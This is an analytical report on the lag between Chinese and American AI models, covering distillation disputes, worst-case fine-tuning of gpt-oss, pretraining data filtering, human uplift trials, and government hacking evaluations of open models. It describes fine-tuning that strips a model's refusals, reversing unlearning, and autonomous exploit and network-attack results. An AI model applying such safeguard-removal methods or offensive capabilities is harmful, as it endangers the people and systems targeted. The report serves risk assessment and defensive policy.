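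In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts but did not name a company.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, principally in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He conceded that distilled models cannot replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted their abilities would hold up over time. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to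 PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

American officials raised distillation by Chinese companies with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

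In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

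The agencies listed the models that each company had used, but not how much each model had helped. Their list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5 among the models distilled to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out months after the first versions of both, so it could have helped only with later updates.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The ministry said the accusations lacked any actual evidence and pointed to the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models and that the technique is widely used.

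American companies can also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This differs legally from distilling OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because Moonshot publishes its weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

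A blanket denial is harder to sustain, because Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found researchers openly describing the practice. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for small Qwen models. Earlier, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training a larger Qwen model. Projects this small show that the practice is normal in China, but they are not evidence of campaigns on the scale that Anthropic and the agencies describe. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

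### How much it helped

The volume of text gives a rough idea of how much distillation could help. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this could meaningfully improve a model's later training. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that his institute built, came to 20 billion tokens.

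CNAS compares Lambert's total with R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI estimates at about 6.4 billion tokens. It says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. The companies also did not take equal shares. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. That may be a little too dismissive, since the upper figure is close to the 4 billion tokens that are enough to distil R1. But DeepSeek asked Claude only to grade an answer in some of the exchanges, and a grade is usually much shorter than a worked solution.

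#### The argument from effort

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. CNAS similarly argues that these are capable, well-funded firms in a highly competitive market, and that continuing to distill would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not helping them.

Distillation is probably worthwhile for Chinese AI companies, but they would distil heavily even if it saved them only a modest part of the work, because a rival model's answers are cheap compared with the alternatives. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more compute without buying chips, which Chinese companies struggle to obtain. Beren says that his own company, Zyphra, prefers models to human experts as a source of training data, because models are vastly cheaper and the quality is nearly as good.

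CNAS also cites evidence that does not depend on effort. It quotes a researcher at Fudan University who wants Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped, which suggests that companies get such data from American models instead. Beren largely agrees about where the data comes from, but thinks China has plenty of experts and could build such an industry quickly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories most because large technology companies have valuable data of their own.

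The two sides are partly answering different questions. Distillation may have supplied much of a model's fine-tuning data, as the agencies believe, but the company might still have reached the same point without it, a little later and at greater cost. The lag depends more on what the company could have done without distillation, which a token count doesn't measure.

#### The case that distillation matters less than it did

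Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is most useful at the start of fine-tuning. A company that collected answers to about a million prompts might still have a lot of work left, including generating and filtering more data and long reinforcement learning. As companies put more compute into reinforcement learning, imitation accounts for a smaller share of the final performance. Teams building open models have also had trouble using the most capable models as teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model has often worked better.

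He makes an exception for domains that are new to the student model. For example, American models are far ahead on CritPt, a physics benchmark, and a follower could make initial progress there by training on a frontier model's answers. This fits the earlier evidence that narrow skills are the easiest to copy. It also means distillation could shorten the lag on a newly important skill even if it did little for a model's general ability.

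The sceptics' case is weakest on reinforcement learning. Beren says that the main bottleneck is building varied tasks and checks that the model cannot cheat, and that companies must do this themselves. Lambert also says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part. Yet Anthropic reports that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, which helps with this bottleneck. CNAS adds that a strong model is valuable as a grader when success is hard to judge, for example after a student model has translated a whole program into another language. Lambert replies that the samples were very few, that grading by model is messy, and that nobody could afford to use a top model this way throughout training. He may be right about the grading, but his reply is less convincing about the tasks, because a company can reuse a good task many times.

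The sources disagree most directly about Kimi K3. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect because Moonshot had too little time, at most about six weeks between Fable 5's general release in June and K3's release on 16 July. Both claims could be true if Moonshot collected a lot of data but could use little of it. K3 scores poorly at writing exploits, which suggests that it did not gain that skill from Fable 5. Moonshot could still have distilled older models, since the agencies also list many that it had longer to use.

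#### What a several-fold saving would be worth

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. The evidence for this is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models reached GPQA scores that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training compute, and MATH scores that would have taken at least a hundred times more. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither measures general ability well.

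Epoch AI therefore looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet people voting on pairs of answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. Neither the savings in tokens nor the reduction in parameters converts neatly into compute.

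A threefold saving is a reasonable assumption for an illustration. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute waited 2.1 years when better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third every year. If distillation also cuts it to a third, once, the remaining gap is 10/3, and the wait is

t = ln(10/3) / ln 3 ≈ 1.1 years

Distillation here saves exactly one year, because it does once what a year of progress does.

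Researchers observe even shorter lags, of about three to eight months. Distillation may be saving more than threefold, but there are several other possible explanations. One is that algorithms are improving faster than the example assumes. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, the follower would wait a year without distillation and about six months with it. Scher's twentyfold estimate already includes the effect of distillation, because he measured how fast followers actually catch up, so the saving should not be subtracted again from the wait it implies.

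The gap in compute between finished models may also be smaller than tenfold, because that figure compares companies' total spending, most of which pays for experiments. Tuning models to benchmarks makes lags look shorter than they are.

Followers also copy ideas. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first, and some used several times less training compute. One of these was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about a tenth of the compute behind o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. By Raschka's count, R1 came out 130 days behind the frontier. If algorithms improved threefold a year, distillation would have had to cut compute nearly sevenfold to explain the rest of the difference on its own. R1-Zero's results suggest instead that DeepSeek had worked out how to make reinforcement learning produce reasoning.

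### Why outsiders cannot settle it

The decisive experiment would be to train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, outside analysts can't do this because they lack the Chinese company's base model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is scattered across the records of many American providers. Even with all three, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and could cost over $1 billion by 2027. The results might also be outdated by the time they were ready, because companies keep finding new uses for a teacher model's outputs.

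A Chinese company could run a smaller version of the experiment on its own models, and some may have done so. It would have little reason to publish the result, because a large effect would support the American accusations and few people in Washington would believe a report of a small one.

Chinese models come closest to American ones on science, mathematics and coding, and lag on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This pattern does not show whether they relied on distillation, because we would expect it if coding and mathematics were the easiest skills to distil, but also if companies with limited compute had concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

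Researchers can still run smaller experiments with open models as both teacher and student, as DeepSeek did with R1. These experiments show how much distillation can improve a model of a given size, and so what a small group behind the frontier might gain from it. They are less useful for judging a model like Kimi K3, whose makers combine distillation with their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

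If American companies blocked distillation, the effect on later Chinese models would come closest to a controlled test of how much distillation helps. Kratsios expects those models to suffer, Interconnected expects a temporary setback, and Beren expects no massive harm. The lag in agentic coding would be the most informative, because MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated their efforts there. But the United States is also restricting China's access to advanced chips, so either measure could cause a late or disappointing model.

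## Controlled trials of fine-tuning and of help to novices

Before OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by fine-tuning it, then tested the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They did this because developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the risks of a model that anyone can retrain.

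Their experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning on a model. Other researchers have compared people with and without AI to measure how much it helps them.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, could collect specialised data and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker resembles a well-funded follower, except that the researchers also used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which a real follower would lack.

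A first round of training nearly eliminated the model's refusals with little effect on its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the biology version also with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

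OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It had rated o3 below High in both biology and hacking, so o3 served as a benchmark. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below High too.

Fine-tuning substantially raised gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests, mostly because the model no longer refused to answer and could use a browser. On OpenAI's own four tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and trailed on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's overall conclusion that gpt-oss remained below o3 therefore rests mainly on its own tests. The fine-tuned model generally scored higher than the other open models, but often by a small margin.

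Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. The model's gain on the hardest competition puzzles was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking itself. Removing refusals did not help because the model had never refused these tests.

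Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the hacking model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts raise its score slowly. The team estimates that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group might be able to run that many attempts offline, but needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

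OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it would add little to the risk from existing open models. Its researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those already were, which made the added risk look larger. But they also used fairly small training sets and a simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools), so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

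Even with perfect measurements, comparing each new open model with existing ones could make every release look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing, because each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### What stronger open models have changed

Open models have since overtaken o3, the model OpenAI used as its reference point. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which are both later than o3, and the two open models reached that level without harmful fine-tuning. In July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Open models are only months behind, so some of those released in 2026 have probably matched ChatGPT Agent in general ability.

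The gpt-oss hacking model failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks, and newer open models are much better at those. A follower today may therefore get more hacking ability by downloading a newer model than OpenAI's researchers got by fine-tuning an older one. But general ability is an imperfect guide to dangerous ability. Kimi K3, for example, is weaker at writing exploits than its general ability would suggest.

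No developer appears to have published a comparable worst-case study of any open model stronger than gpt-oss, so the effect of harmful fine-tuning on these newer models is unknown. It could be smaller than for gpt-oss, because they already use tools well, or larger, because they have more underlying ability to bring out.

The largest open models may be somewhat harder to fine-tune for misuse because of their size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than twenty times as many parameters as gpt-oss. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning and running the largest open models takes so much compute and expertise that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them this way. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

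That protection is limited because only the first attacker has to pay for the fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues also point out that whoever makes a harmful version can pass it on. Later users would need only rented hardware to run it. The framework recommends more cautious capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Most safeguards train a model not to use knowledge it still has, and a little more training can make it use that knowledge again. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), researchers have reversed even "unlearning", which is supposed to remove knowledge from a trained model, by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

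Developers can instead remove dangerous material from a model's initial training text so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. One version of the filter used keywords to flag documents, then a small AI classifier to check them. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

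The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology and no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training.

This is a large improvement over safeguards that fail after a few hundred examples, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models originally trained on. A well-funded follower could afford the compute to train on far more, though finding enough suitable text might be harder. The models were also weak. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, when guessing would give a quarter, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model with trillions of parameters.

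Filtering appeared less effective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The company had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it. Halving the text is much milder than trying to remove all of it, and a capable model may learn the subject well enough from what remains.

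Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the conversation, and that none of the defences they tested withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well has learned much of what an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, but removing that knowledge would probably damage one of the model's most valuable commercial skills. Finally, developers must filter the data before training, so filtering does not affect models that followers have already downloaded.

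### People with and without AI

A dangerous model matters less if people cannot do much with it. Uplift trials test how much they can do, but the trials vary widely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a technical term because the phrase specifies neither the design nor the quantity researchers estimate.

For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta gave 62 employees an hour of hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour of different challenges with both a search engine and its open model Llama 3 405B. Everyone worked in the same order, so any improvement could have come from the first hour's practice rather than from the model. Randomly assigning people to work either with or without the model avoids this problem.

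Several larger or more tightly controlled studies appeared in 2026. In hacking, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people testing the security of a practice network. In biology, the research organisation Active Site put novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices problems to solve on a computer for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

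| Study | Participants | Control group | Models | Main result with AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, from novices to technical users | No AI tools | Closed, 2025 | Mostly no significant difference in completing attacks |
| Yu and colleagues | 40, in pairs matched by experience | No language models | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | Mean score 66 against 27 (p < 0.001) |
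| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Closed, mid-2025 | 5.2% against 6.6% finished (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Mostly closed, mid-2025 | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

#### Hacking

Participants in RAND's trial attempted three complete attacks on practice systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants used models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

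An 18-point gain sounds large, but trials of this size cannot measure such gains precisely. The margin of error for a difference between two completion rates is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. If there had been 39 novices in each group and about half had succeeded, the margin would have been 22 points. The true effect could then have been anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of 40 points. A result that is not significant therefore does not show that AI was useless.

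What help novices got came mainly at the start. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Refusals may also have held them back, since half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. A follower could avoid refusals by using an open model, so trials of closed models may slightly understate how much open models of the same ability would help.

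RAND's result soon became outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding tool that lets a model act on a computer by itself, running models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, with almost no human guidance, for less than $20 in total. RAND's participants had used 2025 models as chatbots and carried out the steps themselves. The follow-up had no human control group or active defenders, and it used closed models, but it suggests that a novice's lack of skill matters much less when the model carries out the steps.

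Yu and colleagues matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience in security testing, and gave one person in each pair a DeepSeek model running in Claude Code, a newer harness. Everyone then had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical networks. People with AI found 15.3 weaknesses on average, and those without found 5.6.

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI did better on both the number of weaknesses and the overall score. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

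2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

where 1, 20 and 190 are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of the 20 pairs could go against the rest. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, even after a correction for testing two measures.

This is strong evidence that AI can help people with some relevant skill, even when the model is not from a leading American laboratory. It does not show that novices would gain as much. The highest individual score came from someone without AI, so skill still mattered at the top.

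The DeepSeek model also scored 76 working alone, more than the average person who used it. But it never got from the outer part of the network into the inner part, which 13 of the 20 people with AI did, compared with three of those without. Using AI also made people less careful. Fifteen of the people with AI tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the others. This might not matter to a criminal, but it would matter to an intelligence service that needs to keep to chosen targets.

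#### Biology

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, three leading AI companies added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. Active Site's trial was the largest public test of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work.

The trial's 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and those who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

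Few people completed the core sequence of tasks, only four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. The interval around the ratio of success with AI to success without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, so AI might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

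Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. On one task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a higher proportion of people with AI than without reached the stage. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The upper end of the interval still makes a very large average uplift from those models unlikely.

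The computer-based study had very different results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones, and in some cases access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

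The gain is too large to dismiss, but a few features of the study may have exaggerated it. Some participants had experience of testing AI models, which most novices lack. Ten of the 57 had AI for some tasks and not for others, and all the participants knew whether they had it.

AI made no clear difference on one set of problems, for which the researchers had given both groups the most relevant published paper. Zhang and colleagues think having the paper explains the result. If so, part of the uplift on other problems came from AI helping people find the right information, which a good library or a knowledgeable colleague could also do.

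### Why test scores and human results diverge

The two biology studies used models from the same period, including some of the same ones, so the models' ability cannot explain why one study found a large uplift and the other hardly any. The main difference is that a model can supply the answer to a computer-based problem, whereas in a laboratory the person still has to do the work by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

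Novices also do not know what to ask, whereas experts write most benchmark questions in precise technical language and include all the relevant details. A beginner may leave out the detail that matters and then fail to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect answers on one specialised task, and that people with AI chose the right materials no more often than people without it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

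Novices may fail to get a correct answer from a model even when the model can produce it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, by 49% to 25% on one set of problems. Some of these novices probably trusted the models too little, since those who deferred to them more tended to do better. In Active Site's trial, 40% of people with AI never uploaded an image, although much of the work was visual. But heavier use of AI did not predict success in that trial, so more practice with chatbots might not have been enough.

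The benefit of AI help is harder to detect in long tasks. Suppose a task has three steps and a person has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%, close to the rate in Active Site's control group. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50%, the chance of completing the task nearly doubles, to 12.5%. With 77 people in each group, that means about ten successes instead of five, a difference that a trial of this size would miss about two times in three. A benchmark that tests each step separately would easily detect the improvement, but most people would still fail the whole task.

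These obstacles should disappear sooner in hacking than in laboratory biology. An AI agent can carry out the steps of a cyberattack itself, as RAND's follow-up showed, and when it does, it matters little whether its user knows the right questions to ask. A language model cannot handle laboratory equipment unless someone connects it to automated machinery. Hong and colleagues caution that such machinery, easier interfaces or newer models specialised in biology could each produce larger effects than they found.

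The trials may also understate what an organisation could gain, because all four tested people working alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers also need to understand uplift to groups and institutions. A state laboratory or an established criminal gang can divide the work among specialists who recognise bad advice. The large gains in Yu and colleagues' study suggest that specialists may benefit more from AI than complete beginners do, although RAND found hints of the opposite on its easiest attack.

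Trials with people take months to run and publish, by which time the models in them are old. Their results are therefore more useful for judging what followers can do than for judging the frontier. The models in RAND's and Active Site's trials were among the best available in the summer of 2025, and open models roughly matched their general ability by the spring of 2026. The modest effects in those trials are therefore a reasonable estimate of how much an open model used as a chatbot could help someone by then. They are probably too low for someone who uses a current open model as an agent.

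## Open models tested on hacking tasks

Models can now carry out many steps of a cyberattack by themselves, so testers can measure an open model's hacking ability without recruiting human participants. They give the model a target and some tools, then record how far it gets on its own. In tests that government institutes ran in the summer of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed frontier models by about four to seven months. The gap depended heavily on the task, and the same model could match frontier models at finding software flaws but be far behind them at turning those flaws into working attacks.

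### Seventy short tasks and one long one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is its first published comparison of open and closed models. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks that each exercise a single skill, such as analysing a compiled program or attacking a website. It rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 8 as requiring more than ten years' experience, and the rest as in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

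GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lags are shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured privately for open models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. CAISI judged the model to be six months behind the frontier overall, so GLM-5.2 was probably somewhat closer to the frontier at hacking than at most other tasks.

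AISI then gave the models a much longer task on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising and measuring attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the range.

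AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell from them whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek run stalled early. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. If a task is simple enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a follower could make dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

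### Kimi K3: many partial successes, few complete ones

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, relies heavily on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how well a model can write *exploits*. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not permit. The test consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google has fixed all of them. For each flaw, the model gets the fix and a copy of V8 without it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can make the program run any code they like.

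Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. CAISI had earlier measured GPT-5.5 at 41% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57%. All of Kimi K3's credit came from lesser milestones. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. The count of complete successes is a better guide to danger than the score, because an attacker who wants to take over a machine gains little from an exploit that only crashes a program.

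Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3's first completion came only about three months after Mythos Preview's.

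Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models. It completed the range in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the closed models. Its other nine runs reached only about step 15 on average. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

How much this unreliability matters depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that will take any victim can try many poorly defended networks and accept that most attempts fail. If a run with Kimi K3 cost about as much as one with GLM-5.2, ten runs would cost less than $500. An intelligence service that wants to break into a specific ministry's network may get only one chance, because a failed attempt could alert the ministry.

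### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

Hacking ability at the frontier rose sharply in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI warned in July that its estimate of how far open models lag the frontier did not show whether they would make the same jump, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched only models that preceded it.

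Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model at the time. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

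GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that the company had the model practise hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai set out to improve flaw-finding and exploit writing also improved more than the company expected.

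Z.ai more than doubled the model's exploit-writing scores in about two months without training a new base model, a much faster gain than the general trend in open models would suggest. A developer that concentrates on one skill can apparently shorten its lag on that skill quickly, even if its overall lag barely changes.

Other testers largely confirmed the improvement. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and rated it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, likens it to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits without human help. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, puts GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos Preview.

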